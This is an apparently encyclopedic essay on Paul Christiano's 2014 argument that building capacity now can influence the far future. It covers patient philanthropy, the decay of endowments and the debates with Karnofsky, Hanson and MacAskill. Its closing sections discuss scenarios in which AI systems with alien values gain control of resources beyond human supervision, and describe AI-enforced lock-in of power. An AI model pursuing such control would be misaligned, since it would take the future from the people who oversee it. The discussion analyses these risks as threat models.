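# Paul Christiano's "We can probably influence the far future"

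## The doubt the post answers

Paul Christiano published *We can probably influence the far future* on 4 May 2014 on *Rational Altruist*, his blog about how to do good effectively. In the post, he argues that people alive now can have a predictable effect on the world even millions of years ahead. If there is a good chance that we will ever have an opportunity for predictable long-term influence, he reasons, then building up our capacity today, for example by investing, already has a predictable long-term effect.

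Christiano was then a graduate student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He also had advisory or research roles at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, and at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good (Stafforini, 2014, *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*). He later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center.

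Christiano writes that his decisions today probably have very long-lasting effects, and that he cares most about activities whose long-term effects will be good. The post opens with the "intense skepticism" he often meets when he says so. The sceptics doubt that anyone can reason usefully about the distant consequences of present choices, though they may accept that such consequences exist.

### Why a large future is not enough

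The far future here means the period from centuries to millions of years or more ahead. People usually care about it because of its size. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), a philosophy dissertation by Beckstead that Christiano's circle read closely, argues that what matters most is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. This outlook later came to be called longtermism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, describes longtermism as a particular concern with making the far future go well, and defends a strong form on which the most important feature of our actions now is their effect on the far future.

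Such arguments usually rely on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Long-Term Future*, an introduction from the effective altruism movement, gives an example. Suppose civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and, if it lasts that long, a further 1% chance of spreading to other planets and lasting 100 trillion years. That is a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years, or 10 billion expected years. On these figures, cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth up to 10,000 expected years of civilisation.

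A sceptic can accept all of that and still object that nobody can tell whether an action will raise or lower the probability of extinction. If an action will shift that probability by one in a million, and is equally likely to add 10,000 expected years or remove them, its expected value is zero, however long the future is. But if someone has a 51% chance of judging the direction correctly, the expected gain is 51% of 10,000 minus 49% of 10,000, or 200 years. "Predictable influence" therefore requires only that one can judge the direction of an effect better than chance before acting. Nobody has to forecast what life will be like in a million years. Still, people distrust this kind of reasoning because the 51% may be a guess, and if the true figure is 49%, the same action loses 200 expected years.

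The judgement is harder over longer periods because effects tend to wash out, fading until later history is, in expectation, what it would have been anyway. Some effects disappear, while others continue in directions nobody could have foreseen. This worry is much older than the debate Christiano joined. G. E. Moore wrote in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no one who thinks rationally about consequences would be guided by a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead.

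### Holden Karnofsky's version

Christiano names no sceptics in his opening paragraphs. But he had argued about these matters with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who left an unusually full record of his doubts.

In August 2013 Christiano, Karnofsky and three others recorded a telephone discussion, transcribed as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). Flow-through effects are the later consequences of an immediate benefit. Christiano thought that people understood very little about the long-run effects of reducing poverty or speeding up technology, and that these effects deserved more research. GiveWell had put a great deal of effort into measuring how many infant deaths mosquito nets prevent. Christiano's side suggested that it would learn more by asking what fewer infant deaths do to a country after 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed that such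 questions were very important but doubted that an hour spent on them would yield anything. He expected guesswork, and he could not imagine dropping an intuitively promising cause because of a rough calculation about events thousands of years off.

Karnofsky took the same position in a January 2014 conversation with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). He called estimates of the number of future lives speculation but accepted a vastly valuable future for the sake of argument. He then drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment, flat for most of history and steep since the Industrial Revolution. If reaching the stars lies far up that curve, he reasoned, the task is to keep it rising, and a disaster that knocks humanity off it should worry us about as much as extinction. Yudkowsky objected that the route to the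 far future probably involved some break with present trends, such as self-improving AI, and that ordinary progress was a poor guide to it.

The clearest statement of this doubt is in an edited email exchange from early 2014 between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Karnofsky writes that he values future people as much as present people, though he is unsure whether creating a person is as good as saving one. He has studied the situation in Africa and sees a path to doing a lot of good there, but he sees no path he feels good about for the far future. He compares himself to a dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week on whatever would help Africa most, and he would tell the dentist to spend the week on dentistry.

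Yudkowsky answered with an example of a mistake he had made. In 2009 he had suspected that economists' plans for the recession would achieve nothing, because macroeconomics was too poor a science to guide policy. By 2014 he believed that the Federal Reserve had turned a potential depression into a recession, and that officials who shared his earlier despair would have let the depression happen. Karnofsky replied that this missed his point, which was that Yudkowsky, knowing what he knew in 2009, should have handed control of the Federal Reserve back to its chairman if anyone had offered it to him. Karnofsky had never thought that the Federal Reserve itself should give up.

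The reply narrows the dispute a good deal. Karnofsky's doubt is about what a particular person knows at a particular time, and he says he should learn more about AI and other extreme risks. It doesn't imply that no one can ever influence the far future. Yudkowsky's example does little to answer the broader scepticism that Christiano describes, because a central bank sees the results of its decisions within a few years and can correct them, whereas no one gets that kind of feedback about the far future.

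Two months after Christiano's post, Karnofsky made these thoughts his public position in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future*. He accepts that most of the good people do may come through effects on future generations. But in his view, the developments that look best in hindsight, from the steam engine to countless small economic improvements, came from people who took a solid opportunity in front of them. He knows of few great benefits from people who acted on theories about the distant future. He concludes that someone who sees no robust way to make a huge difference to the future should make a small, robust difference to the present. Yet he also calls the reduction of global catastrophic risks a promising field for philanthropy, and allows that people with deeper knowledge may take long shots.

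The historical argument is weaker than it looks because very few people before the twentieth century tried to shape events thousands of years away. A short list of successes is therefore little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Still, given that short list, anyone who claims to have found a method has to show that it works.

### What kinds of change could last

Seven months before the post, 80,000 Hours' *Influencing the Far Future* (2013) had tried to meet that burden directly. The article has no byline, but Stafforini's bibliography lists it under Christiano and dates it 7 October.

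Christiano concedes a lot to the sceptics. Over millions of years even the most basic features of a society are likely to change, so a reform has nothing stable to build on. Most of the features that people can alter are also in constant motion. A push only delays those that are settling towards one stable outcome, and later variation swamps its effect on those that keep varying. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after any nudge, and moving it for good takes a surface with two hollows and a push strong enough to carry it over the ridge between them. Christiano therefore looks for situations with more than one stable outcome. The economist Robin Hanson argues similarly in *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe* that disturbed quantities tend to return to where they were, and that points at which a push could tip them into a new equilibrium are rare.

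Researchers, mostly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had by then found four broad kinds of change that might pass the test. The most obvious is extinction. If all life on Earth died out, it might never be replaced. Preventing an early extinction could therefore matter for billions of years, provided that life here has some real chance of producing a healthy civilisation beyond Earth.

A change in values might last too. A civilisation with sufficiently advanced technology could work to ensure that its successors share its core values, and those successors could do the same. Christiano uses "values" broadly, for anything from the aims of a powerful government to inherited dispositions in the population. More has to go right for values to last than for extinction to, since each generation has to succeed in passing them on.

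Speedup is an odd item on the list because its effect lasts, yet Christiano reports a consensus that it hardly alters the value of the future. If people make progress slightly faster this year, every later event may happen slightly earlier. Suppose that civilisation lasts a billion years, each about equally good, and that a burst of progress makes everything happen one year sooner. If the end also comes a year sooner, the same history has only started earlier, and its total value is unchanged. If something external fixes the date of the end, civilisation gains one year, a billionth of the whole. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth a thousand times as much. Hanson, by contrast, calls a change in the speed of innovation and growth the one robust way to have a big influence on the distant future. Both views can be right, because a change can be large and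 dependable without making the future much better or worse. Speed would matter more if it changed where civilisation ends up, for instance by bringing a dangerous technology before anyone knew how to handle it.

The last kind, unanticipated effects, is a placeholder. Some standards or norms might become entrenched and last for a very long time. Christiano admits that nobody can yet explain in detail how this would happen, but he thinks it might be possible to judge indirectly whether the unforeseen effects of a choice tend to be good or bad.

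Few actions directly affect any of these things. Christiano gives the example of the design of the United States government in the 18th century. The choices made then seem unlikely to last for millions of years themselves, but they have shaped two centuries of events and, among much else, affect the risk of a war that destroys all life on Earth. Such a war would be a permanent change. So a decision with no direct long-term effect can still influence the far future if its consequences change the chance of an event that has one. Christiano adds that each step in the chain of consequences spreads the impact out and makes it more uncertain, so the chain has to lead to a lasting change before the impact fades.

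The example is stronger evidence that people can influence the far future than that they can predict the effects of their influence. The framers of the constitution could not have known about nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how they could have judged whether their design would make nuclear war more or less likely.

As for what to do, the 80,000 Hours article records four strategies that were popular at the time among people who cared explicitly about the far future, without endorsing any of them:

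- movement building, which gathers people who want to act altruistically and think carefully, so that they can carry out the best projects, "whatever those turn out to be";
- managing the impacts of AI, the work of MIRI among others;
- analysing far-future effects, as the Future of Humanity Institute did;
- capacity building, chiefly better forecasting, better group decisions and better methods in philanthropy.

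Christiano warns that building people's capacities helps only if it lets them solve problems faster than they create them, since most of these altruists expected humanity's greatest challenges to be of its own making. He is optimistic because he thinks most people's aims roughly agree with what is good in the long run, so bad outcomes come disproportionately from error. He applies the same reasoning to education, poverty relief and economic growth, which brings him close to Karnofsky, though he notes that some altruists doubted whether faster growth was good on balance. For example, if moral progress depends on younger generations replacing older ones, a faster economy fits more activity into each generation, so that replacement has less influence.

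Movement building and capacity building already point towards the 2014 argument, because neither requires knowing in advance which project will matter. But in the article's account, something done today affects the far future only if it lasts or sets off events that end in extinction, entrenched values or another lasting change. A sceptic can ask how anyone could have foreseen the direction of each chain of events. In his May 2014 post, Christiano instead grants that the opportunity to influence the far future may not exist yet, and asks what follows if there is a good chance that it will.

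## The argument for building capacity now, and its weak points

Christiano argues on *Rational Altruist* that if there is a good chance of a future opportunity, then building capacity today has a predictable, though indirect, effect on the far future. Capacity here means resources that people can use later for aims they have not yet settled, including money, knowledge, skills and organised groups. An opportunity is a future moment when people with such resources could predictably and lastingly change the far future.

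The conditional is Christiano's. The following reconstruction spells out the steps it relies on:

1. An opportunity will probably arise at some time.
2. Capacity that people build now will last until then.
3. Whoever holds it by then will use it for aims similar to those of the people who built it.
4. Therefore, building capacity now has a predictable effect on the far future, in a direction its builders would favour.

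The argument doesn't require anyone to foresee a long chain of events. It is also harder to reject, because someone who says that we can't predict our influence today has not yet denied the first premise. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* says that a full denial would require every option open to society to have a negligible effect on the expected value of the far future. It would also require near certainty that no better option will ever appear and that research could not find one. But a sceptic can grant the first premise and dispute the next two, which are ordinary empirical claims about how long money and institutions last and whom they end up serving.

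### Why better opportunities may come later

Christiano (2013) had defended a more modest version of the first premise eleven months before the post, in *The best reason to give later*. He argued that the best opportunities donors can find in the near future will very probably be better than the best they can find this year. Researchers had rigorously assessed only a small fraction of charities. In the areas they had studied, the best projects did far more good than the worst, and it often took detailed analysis to tell them apart. He expected similar gaps in speculative fields such as political advocacy. In his view, a donor who gives now to a charity a tenth as effective as the one they expect to find in ten years does only slightly better than one who wastes the money.

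Christiano wanted to put off most giving but keep paying for research and exploratory projects. Altruists learn mostly from what they do, so if they all stopped giving, they would mostly stop finding better things to fund. Donors could meanwhile put their money in donor-advised funds, which commit it to charity but let them choose the charity later.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, puts numbers on the value of waiting for better knowledge. Suppose you have a 60% chance of using some money well and a later person has an 80% chance, and that using it well is worth 1 and using it badly is worth nothing. He reasons that you should pass the money on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 in value. Passing it on can be better even if the later person might have a worse option than yours. If your best option is worth 1, and theirs is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5,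 theirs is worth 1.25 on average. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average falls to 0.65 and you should spend the money yourself.

There is good evidence for this kind of improvement over a decade or two, since donors have seen their own best guesses change. But the 2014 argument involves waiting until an opportunity arises, however long that takes, and over such periods, whether the capacity survives matters more than how much anyone learns.

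### How specific the effect can be

Christiano also claims that we can have "a fairly detailed and specific effect on the very far future", even though his argument is meant to work for people who can foresee almost nothing about it. Capacity could have such an effect because its later holders would fill in the details. Similarly, a grandmother who puts money in trust for a newborn's education can't know whether the child will study law or marine biology, but she can predict that the money will help the child get the education they want, down to details she knows nothing about.

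This reading needs a strong version of the third premise, because holders who share only the builders' general goodwill will produce only a generally good result. The opportunity must also allow a detailed effect. Preventing extinction, one of the lasting changes that 80,000 Hours listed in 2013, determines whether there is a future but very little about what people do with it. Hanson, in *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe*, favours influencing the pace of innovation and growth, which is cruder still because the pace can only go up or down. A small group could have a detailed effect if the opportunity allowed it to entrench particular values or keep control of resources for a very long time. The premise that some opportunity will arise does not guarantee one of this kind, so the argument supports a predictable effect better than a specific one.

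### How much capacity survives the wait

A small calculation shows how large the effect might be. The figures are only an illustration. Suppose that the only possible opportunity comes T years from now, with probability p. Let s be the chance that capacity gets through any one year with its aims intact, and let r be its yearly growth relative to the rest of the world, so that r = 1.01 means it gains 1% a year on everyone else. For each unit of today's share of the world's resources, the expected share available at the opportunity is

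p × (s × r)^T

With p = 0.2, s = 0.98 and r = 1.01, expected capacity shrinks by about 1% a year, because 0.98 × 1.01 is 0.9898. The result is about 0.12 after 50 years and 0.0012 after 500. A group that sets aside a millionth of the world's wealth can therefore expect to apply 0.12 millionths to an opportunity 50 years away. The table keeps p and r the same and varies the yearly chance of loss.

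| Yearly chance of loss | 50 years | 200 years | 500 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5% | 0.033 | 0.00015 | 0.000000003 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.026 | 0.0012 |
| 0.5% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 2.4 |

The break-even point is where s × r equals 1, here a loss of just under 1% a year. If losses are higher, the opportunity has to come fairly soon for saving to achieve much. If they are lower, capacity keeps growing, at least until it makes up so much of the world's wealth that it can no longer outgrow the rest. Christiano's argument therefore works only if the opportunity is near or losses are smaller than relative growth. A fund that loses wealth at the break-even rate has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, so the rate is not absurdly demanding. Even 0.0012 is more than zero, so a very distant opportunity still leaves some predictable effect, but Christiano promises a significant one.

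One reason to think r can exceed 1 is that interest rates partly reflect impatience, as *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* points out. RPTP is the "rate of pure time preference", the degree to which people prefer welfare sooner simply because it is sooner. If all investors were perfectly patient, a 7% interest rate would mean that a unit of welfare would cost about 7% more next year, and a philanthropist would gain nothing by waiting. Because real investors are impatient, part of the interest is a reward for waiting, and a patient philanthropist can collect it. MacAskill calculates that a return one percentage point above world growth would multiply a fund's share of the world economy by seven in 200 years, but he doesn't include a yearly risk of loss. With a 2% yearly risk, the fund's expected share after 200 years would be 13% of its starting share.

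### Hanson's googol

Robin Hanson's best-known argument for long-term investment is that a 2% annual return adds up to a googol (10^100) over 12,000 years, even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that people that far off will exist or receive the money. He asked how anyone who is not eager to invest for such people can claim to care about them. The LessWrong post *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes the passage, and its writer promises to set aside money and time for people 12,000 years from now unless someone finds a good argument against doing so.

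Commenters found several weak points in the argument. Hanson's figure counts absolute wealth, but influence over a shared decision also depends on how much everyone else can spend. A $1,000 investment is one part in 80 billion of an $80 trillion world economy, and if both grow at 2%, that share will be the same after 12,000 years. Growth also can't continue for that long. MacAskill calculates that after 10,000 years at 2%, the economy would amount to 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

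Another commenter objected that Hanson applies his 1 in 1,000 discount only once, although a fund can fail in any year. A fund with a 0.01% yearly risk of total loss has a 30% chance of lasting 12,000 years. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance is about 4 in 10^53. A 2% return more than makes up for a 1% risk in expectation, so this objection alone does not refute Hanson's argument. But once the rest of the world is also growing at 2%, r equals 1 and nothing makes up for the losses.

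### Value drift and confiscation

In the same comments, the essayist Gwern cites an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, which is the 4.5% yearly loss in the table. The Islamic world had many thousands of waqfs, charities meant to last for ever, but few of them survived or saw their endowments grow. He knows of no surviving endowed temple or hospital from the countless ones in the Greco-Roman world. Size can add to the risk. By his account, the Catholic Church held about a quarter of England when the Crown took its property, and Japan's Buddhist monasteries grew into military powers until the warlord Oda Nobunaga crushed them.

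Money can also survive but end up serving other ends through value drift, a change in the aims of those who hold capacity. Gwern mentions conservatives who complain that liberals captured the Ford Foundation. A loose charter lets later trustees change an organisation's purpose, while a strict one can hold it to a purpose that has become useless. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's work on the timing of donations lists changes in a donor's own values among the considerations. In 2013, Christiano had a similar worry about groups, that the values or intellectual standards of a growing altruist movement might decline until it was no longer much use for finding better projects.

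Drift can do more damage than the formula allows, because the formula assigns zero value to capacity whose aims have changed. At a 2% yearly loss, there is a 36% chance that the capacity is intact after 50 years. Suppose that in half of the remaining 64% of cases, it has passed undiminished to people who want the opposite of what the founders wanted. The result then falls from 0.12 to about 0.015. With slightly worse drift it would be negative, and the founders would have done better not to build the capacity.

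Philip Trammell, an economist who works on patient philanthropy, disputes how much the historical record proves. He argues that when one conquest closes a thousand waqfs, those failures are not independent, so the yearly risk for a new fund could be fairly low even if every old one has failed. He also asks whether the failed charities were all meant to be permanent. Gwern answers that religious and family foundations almost certainly were. Another commenter argues that the risk of confiscation has fallen strikingly in advanced societies and that a future legal system could be extremely stable. Sceptics in the thread reply that futures in which the risk rises are just as easy to describe.

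That uncertainty helps the saver. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the yearly loss is 4.5% and a 10% chance that it is 0.5%. Averaging the results of the two cases at 500 years gives about 0.24, nearly all of it from the case where the fund is durable. Putting the average loss of 4.1% into the formula instead would wrongly give about 0.00000002. So a saver needs to believe only that there is a real chance of very low losses, not that capacity will probably last. This doesn't settle whether a large expected value that rests on one favourable case should persuade anyone, and several commenters felt that the argument was close to demanding money on the strength of a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

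*The Case for Strong Longtermism* responds to the objection about drift by proposing a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) with a mission to benefit the far future. It argues that although future governments might misuse the fund, the constitution could protect its mission, and compound returns would make up for the remaining risk. This assumes that relative growth exceeds losses, which is the point in dispute, and the paper gives no figures. Constitutional protection faces Gwern's dilemma about strict charters. The formula also treats p and s as unrelated, but an opportunity to change the far future may well come in a time of upheaval, when property is least secure.

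### Putting it off for ever

If capacity does grow while it is unused, there may always be a reason to keep waiting. *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a donor whose money doubles every 50 years. After 200 years the money can do 16 times as much good, so the donor waits. The same reasoning applies after 200 years and again after 400, so the donor's trustees keep investing and the money never helps anyone.

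The post suggests two reasons the waiting would not go on forever, though neither is very comforting. At some point the fund may be able to solve all the world's problems, and if not, the universe will eventually end, so waiting must stop being worthwhile before then. The problem is worse for a donor who values only the welfare of people alive at the moment of decision. Each time the donor decides, waiting a little longer looks better, and by the time anyone spends the money, the people it was first meant for have died. The donor could make a binding commitment to spend it by a certain date, but would regret that commitment when the date arrived and there were new people to care about.

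A commenter replies that waiting is not always better. As the world gets richer, each dollar does less good, and if that decline roughly matches the return on investment, the donor gains nothing by waiting. MacAskill adds that the growth of knowledge will eventually slow, and that each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

Christiano's version of the argument has a built-in stopping point, since the purpose of building capacity is to use it when an opportunity arises. If each generation could only build capacity for the next, no one would ever affect the far future. But the opportunity is hard to recognise, because trustees can always suspect that a better one is still to come. The temptation to wait forever is strongest when capacity grows faster than people lose it, which is also when the danger of losing everything is less serious. If losses exceed growth, each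 year of delay reduces the capacity trustees can expect to have, so they have good reason to take the first decent opportunity.

### Whether the best time is now

A donor who accepts all of this might still think that the opportunity has already come and that saving would be a mistake, but MacAskill doubts it. He measures how influential a time is by how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it, and he tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live.

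One of his arguments is about base rates. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. To raise that chance to one in ten for ourselves, we would need evidence about 10 million times more likely if we are among them than if we are not. A good randomised trial with a borderline significant result gives a factor of about three, whereas the case for our special importance consists of informal arguments. His other argument is historical. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and thought slavery natural. Such a person would have done better to pass their money on to us, and people in future centuries may well see us in the same way.

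This supports Christiano's first premise, since it makes a better opportunity later more likely. But it can also mean that the opportunity is a long way off. MacAskill says it doesn't much matter for a decision today whether the most influential time is a century or a thousand years away, because either gives us a reason to save. That is true only if the saved capacity doesn't shrink. With the 2% yearly loss in the example, the result is 0.07 after 100 years and 0.000007 after 1,000. He notes that even a slim chance of passing resources on for longer than that could be worth a great deal, which is again the favourable case in ten. The base-rate argument also applies to every generation, including one that does live at the decisive time, so trustees who gave it too much weight would let the opportunity pass.

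MacAskill concedes that our time is unusual in some ways. Humanity lives on one planet and its economy is tiny compared with what it might become, so any given sum is an unusually large share of that economy. Technology is also changing much faster than it can keep changing for long, which makes it more likely that people will soon invent something that decides the course of the future. He thinks these facts make it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but he isn't convinced that those people are alive now.

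By 2021, Christiano's idea had become a standard part of the case for longtermism. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley cite his post when they propose a foundation or donor-advised fund that would hold its money until it found a promising chance to influence the far future. They expect such a fund to do especially well because both its value and people's knowledge of what works are likely to grow. Their example of such a chance is the period before advanced AI is widely deployed. If that period comes within decades, the fund has a fair chance of surviving until then but little time to grow. At 1% a year relative to the world, its share would increase by only 64% in 50 years, even with no losses, so most of the gain from waiting would have to come from what people learn in the meantime.

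## Why Christiano thought AI could be the opportunity

Ten days after his post on the far future, Christiano described an opportunity of the kind he had in mind. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), he argues that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences. By contrast, who was rich a thousand years ago has had little effect on today's world, or at least little that anyone could have predicted at the time. If AI changes this, those who hold resources when it arrives could keep their influence for a very long time. Christiano stresses that he is trying to work out what is likely, not what would be good.

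### A world in which shares last

Christiano begins with a model that he calls naive and "empirically untenable". In it, people use this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever owns a resource also owns what it produces. If everyone reinvests everything, a group with 1% of the world's resources keeps that share indefinitely. If others spend part of their income while the group still reinvests everything, its share grows. For example, if capital earns 10% a year and the rest of the world spends half of what it earns, the group's resources grow by 10% a year and everyone else's by 5%, so the group's share roughly doubles in 15 years. Eventually the most patient savers own nearly everything, and the shares hardly change after that.

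Christiano applies the model to values rather than people. He thinks of each person as a mixture of values, from concern for strangers to self-interest. A value "controls" a resource when someone uses it to serve that value. A fortune therefore counts as lost after enough value drift, even if the money survives.

The real economy looks nothing like this, and patient savers don't dominate it. Christiano thinks this is mainly because people are the world's most important resource, and nobody can control the next generation. He gives four reasons why a 1% share doesn't last, and argues that machine intelligence could reverse each one.

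| | Today | With human-level machine intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing on values | Children only partly share their elders' values, and adults change their minds too. | Owners choose the values of new machines, so values that 1% of machines hold can keep their 1%. |
| Wages | Someone with 1% of all capital receives only about 0.3% of world product, because most income is wages. | Machines do the work, so someone who owns 1% of them also receives 1% of the income from labour. |
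| Taxes and seizure | Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. | Machines may gain political representation, which would protect the values they hold. |
| Death | Owners die, and the managers who take over have slightly different values. | An owner can design a manager with exactly the same values, and copies of it can carry on indefinitely. |

Christiano assumes here that cheap machines have pushed human wages below what a person needs to live on. He thinks this is inevitable, and desirable if people manage it properly. Humans would still matter as owners who make decisions, but not as workers.

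Whether an owner's share of capital shrinks depends on how much everyone else invests, so Christiano's claim that their influence will decay unless they also capture a similar share of all wages needs correcting. Suppose people invest a quarter of world product. Someone who owns 1% of capital, earns 0.3% of world product and reinvests all of those earnings would account for 1.2% of the world's investment, so their share of capital would slowly rise. Wages explain why 1% of capital brings much less than 1% of the influence, but that influence would fade only through unreliable heirs, taxes and imperfect managers.

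Christiano also considers whether bad luck might scatter wealth however carefully people manage it. He argues that if accidents destroy 1% of everything each year, the world grows more slowly but each owner's share stays the same. If luck instead moves wealth from owners to strangers, then in a machine economy those strangers are also a kind of capital, and someone with 1% of the world's resources can own 1% of them. This works only for investors who can buy a share of everything.

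If the model is right, capacity people build today has to survive only until AI arrives, because the yearly risk of losing it would then fall close to zero. Such an opportunity would also allow the detailed effect Christiano had promised, since owners could use their share for whatever they valued.

Christiano calls this hardening of influence plausible but "very far from certain". He worries most that influence may also shift during the transition, perhaps largely to machines with alien values. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a world that ends with a bang and one that ends with a whimper. Even without a catastrophe, humanity could permanently lose most of what its future might have been. Christiano points out that being broad-minded enough to let the machines have their share is itself a human preference, and he sees no more reason to expect broad-mindedness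 of machines than of bacteria or corporations.

### Three predictions about AI

Christiano gave his broader view of AI in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* in August 2014. He put the chance of human-level AI in his lifetime at more than 1 in 5 in the version on Rational Altruist, and at more than 1 in 4 in his copy on Medium.

Christiano predicts that growth will become at least ten times faster. Ten thousand years ago, the world economy took more than 1,500 years to double. It took about 150 years in the 17th century and about 15 in the 20th, so further acceleration wouldn't be surprising, although growth has departed from this trend since about 1950. He also describes how AI could cause this acceleration. Suppose a year of research halves the cost of running an AI. Once AIs do the research, the same budget pays for twice as many researchers, who halve the cost again in six months,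 and then again in three. Christiano doesn't expect progress to be this regular, but he thinks diminishing returns will stop it only far beyond human level. Even without better technology, factories could build robots much faster than people can raise children.

He also predicts that human wages will fall, probably by a lot. Machines have not yet put people out of work permanently, but horses were useful alongside carriages until engines replaced them.

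Christiano's last prediction is that human values will no longer be the only ones shaping the future. Humans are now almost the only force that steers the world towards a goal, since things like asteroids and shifting continents have none. This makes him optimistic that people will get roughly the future they want if they survive, but automation could introduce other goals. It would be surprising today if PepsiCo came to control 30% of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission that no human cared about, because the company consists of people who work for other people. A company run by machines could be different, because seven billion humans could hardly supervise the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers. Christiano also doubts that most people would try very hard to, since they don't much mind whether those who control distant resources share their long-term values.

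He considers the first two changes likely and good on balance. He doubts that regulation will prevent them, because people alive today would lose too much if growth stopped. The change in whose values shape the future is more speculative and probably bad, and he thinks it matters most in the long run. This change is the easiest to prevent, because controlling machines' goals would require far less sacrifice than giving up the growth they bring.

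### From saving to working on AI

These odds support only a weak form of the capacity argument's first premise, that an opportunity will probably arise. If there is a 1-in-5 chance of human-level AI within 50 years and an even chance that it makes influence last, the chance of the opportunity is 1 in 10, which is less than most people would call "good". With a 2% yearly loss and 1% relative growth, each unit of capacity saved today is then worth about 0.06 units at the opportunity, in expectation.

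The danger of alien values is a more direct reason to work on AI. A fund that owns a millionth of the world's resources when the distribution of influence becomes fixed would direct a millionth of the future, but it would achieve very little if other people would have used that share about as well. If research reduced by one in a million the chance that machines take everything and make nothing worthwhile of it, that research would be worth a millionth of the whole future. Christiano had reason to prefer this route, since he had already argued on *Rational Altruist* that changing society's long-term values was not a particularly desirable goal for altruists. He also included managing the impacts of AI in a list of strategies he drew up in 2013.

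The drawback of working on AI directly is that one has to judge now whether the work makes a bad outcome less likely, whereas someone who saves can decide later what will help. The sceptic's original question about direction therefore applies here too, though over decades rather than millions of years.

### Where faster progress stood

In May 2013, Christiano had been enthusiastic about technology in general. He suggested in *Contributing to tech progress* that speeding up technological progress might be one of the most efficient ways to make the world richer, though he had little quantitative evidence. Donors could support technology companies, subsidise research or offer prizes. He warned that funding one field raises researchers' pay and draws them away from other fields, so the net gain is smaller than it looks.

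But making the world richer is not the same as improving the far future. The same year, in *How useful is "Progress"?*, he argued that faster progress brings the same future sooner, in line with the consensus he reported for 80,000 Hours. In October 2014, he added in *On progress and prosperity* that progress has to level off long before civilisation ends, so our distant descendants will reach the same plateau however fast we progress now. He also thought that humans create nearly all the lasting dangers, so he expected faster progress to hasten those dangers almost as much as the means of dealing with them.

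He therefore considered "differential" intellectual progress, which improves our ability to solve problems relative to our ability to create them, about ten times as important as progress in general. He thought faster AI development would greatly benefit people alive now, but that understanding where AI was going was probably more important. He also thought better decision-making mattered more than the benefits of automation. He found it painful to be on the anti-progress side of arguments, because he believed that society greatly underestimates what growth does for the next few generations.

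One commenter objected that the timing of some threats, such as an asteroid or an alien civilisation, doesn't depend on human progress, so a more advanced humanity would be better prepared for them. A reply put the combined risk at less than 0.01% a year. On that figure, bringing the whole world's progress forward by a year would avoid at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster. If AI also came a year sooner, and the lost year of preparation raised the chance of a bad outcome by 1 in 1,000, the harm would be ten times the benefit. So the objection shows that faster progress has some lasting value, but not that it should be the priority.

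### Whether values could last for millions of years

Christiano only sketched how machines could preserve their owners' values. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, works out the details. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argue that it would make lock-in technologically feasible. Lock-in here means a state in which values, institutions or the distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time.

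Christiano's first reason is that an institution could store an entire mind and ask it what it thinks about each new case, instead of relying on a written constitution that leaves a lot to interpretation. Digital error correction would keep the copy accurate for millions or even billions of years, and copies in many places would protect it against accidents.

A mind that keeps learning might still change its values. The institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original whenever it faced an important decision, and tell that copy only what it needed to know. It could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer, or take a majority vote to cancel out random drift. Machines with routine jobs could regularly go back to a well-tested state. A very cautious institution could even forbid the kinds of philosophical reasoning that might change its machines' values.

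Outside threats remain, such as asteroids and volcanoes. These endanger civilisation mainly by filling the air with enough dust to block sunlight for a few years, and an AI civilisation could prepare other sources of energy. An institution with uncontested economic and military power could also watch for rivals and stop them from arming. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, unless it met a more powerful alien civilisation. They claim only that this is feasible, and perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution whose goals they could never revise.

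Their analysis is good support for what Christiano says about passing on values and finding managers. It is much weaker support for his claim about taxes and seizure, because their most durable institution has the backing of most of the world's powers, whereas an owner with 1% of the world's resources has to coexist with those who control the other 99%. Christiano answers that machines with equal political representation would have no particular reason to lose from redistribution. But under majority rule, 51% of voters can still take what belongs to the other 49%, so equal representation alone doesn't protect a small share.

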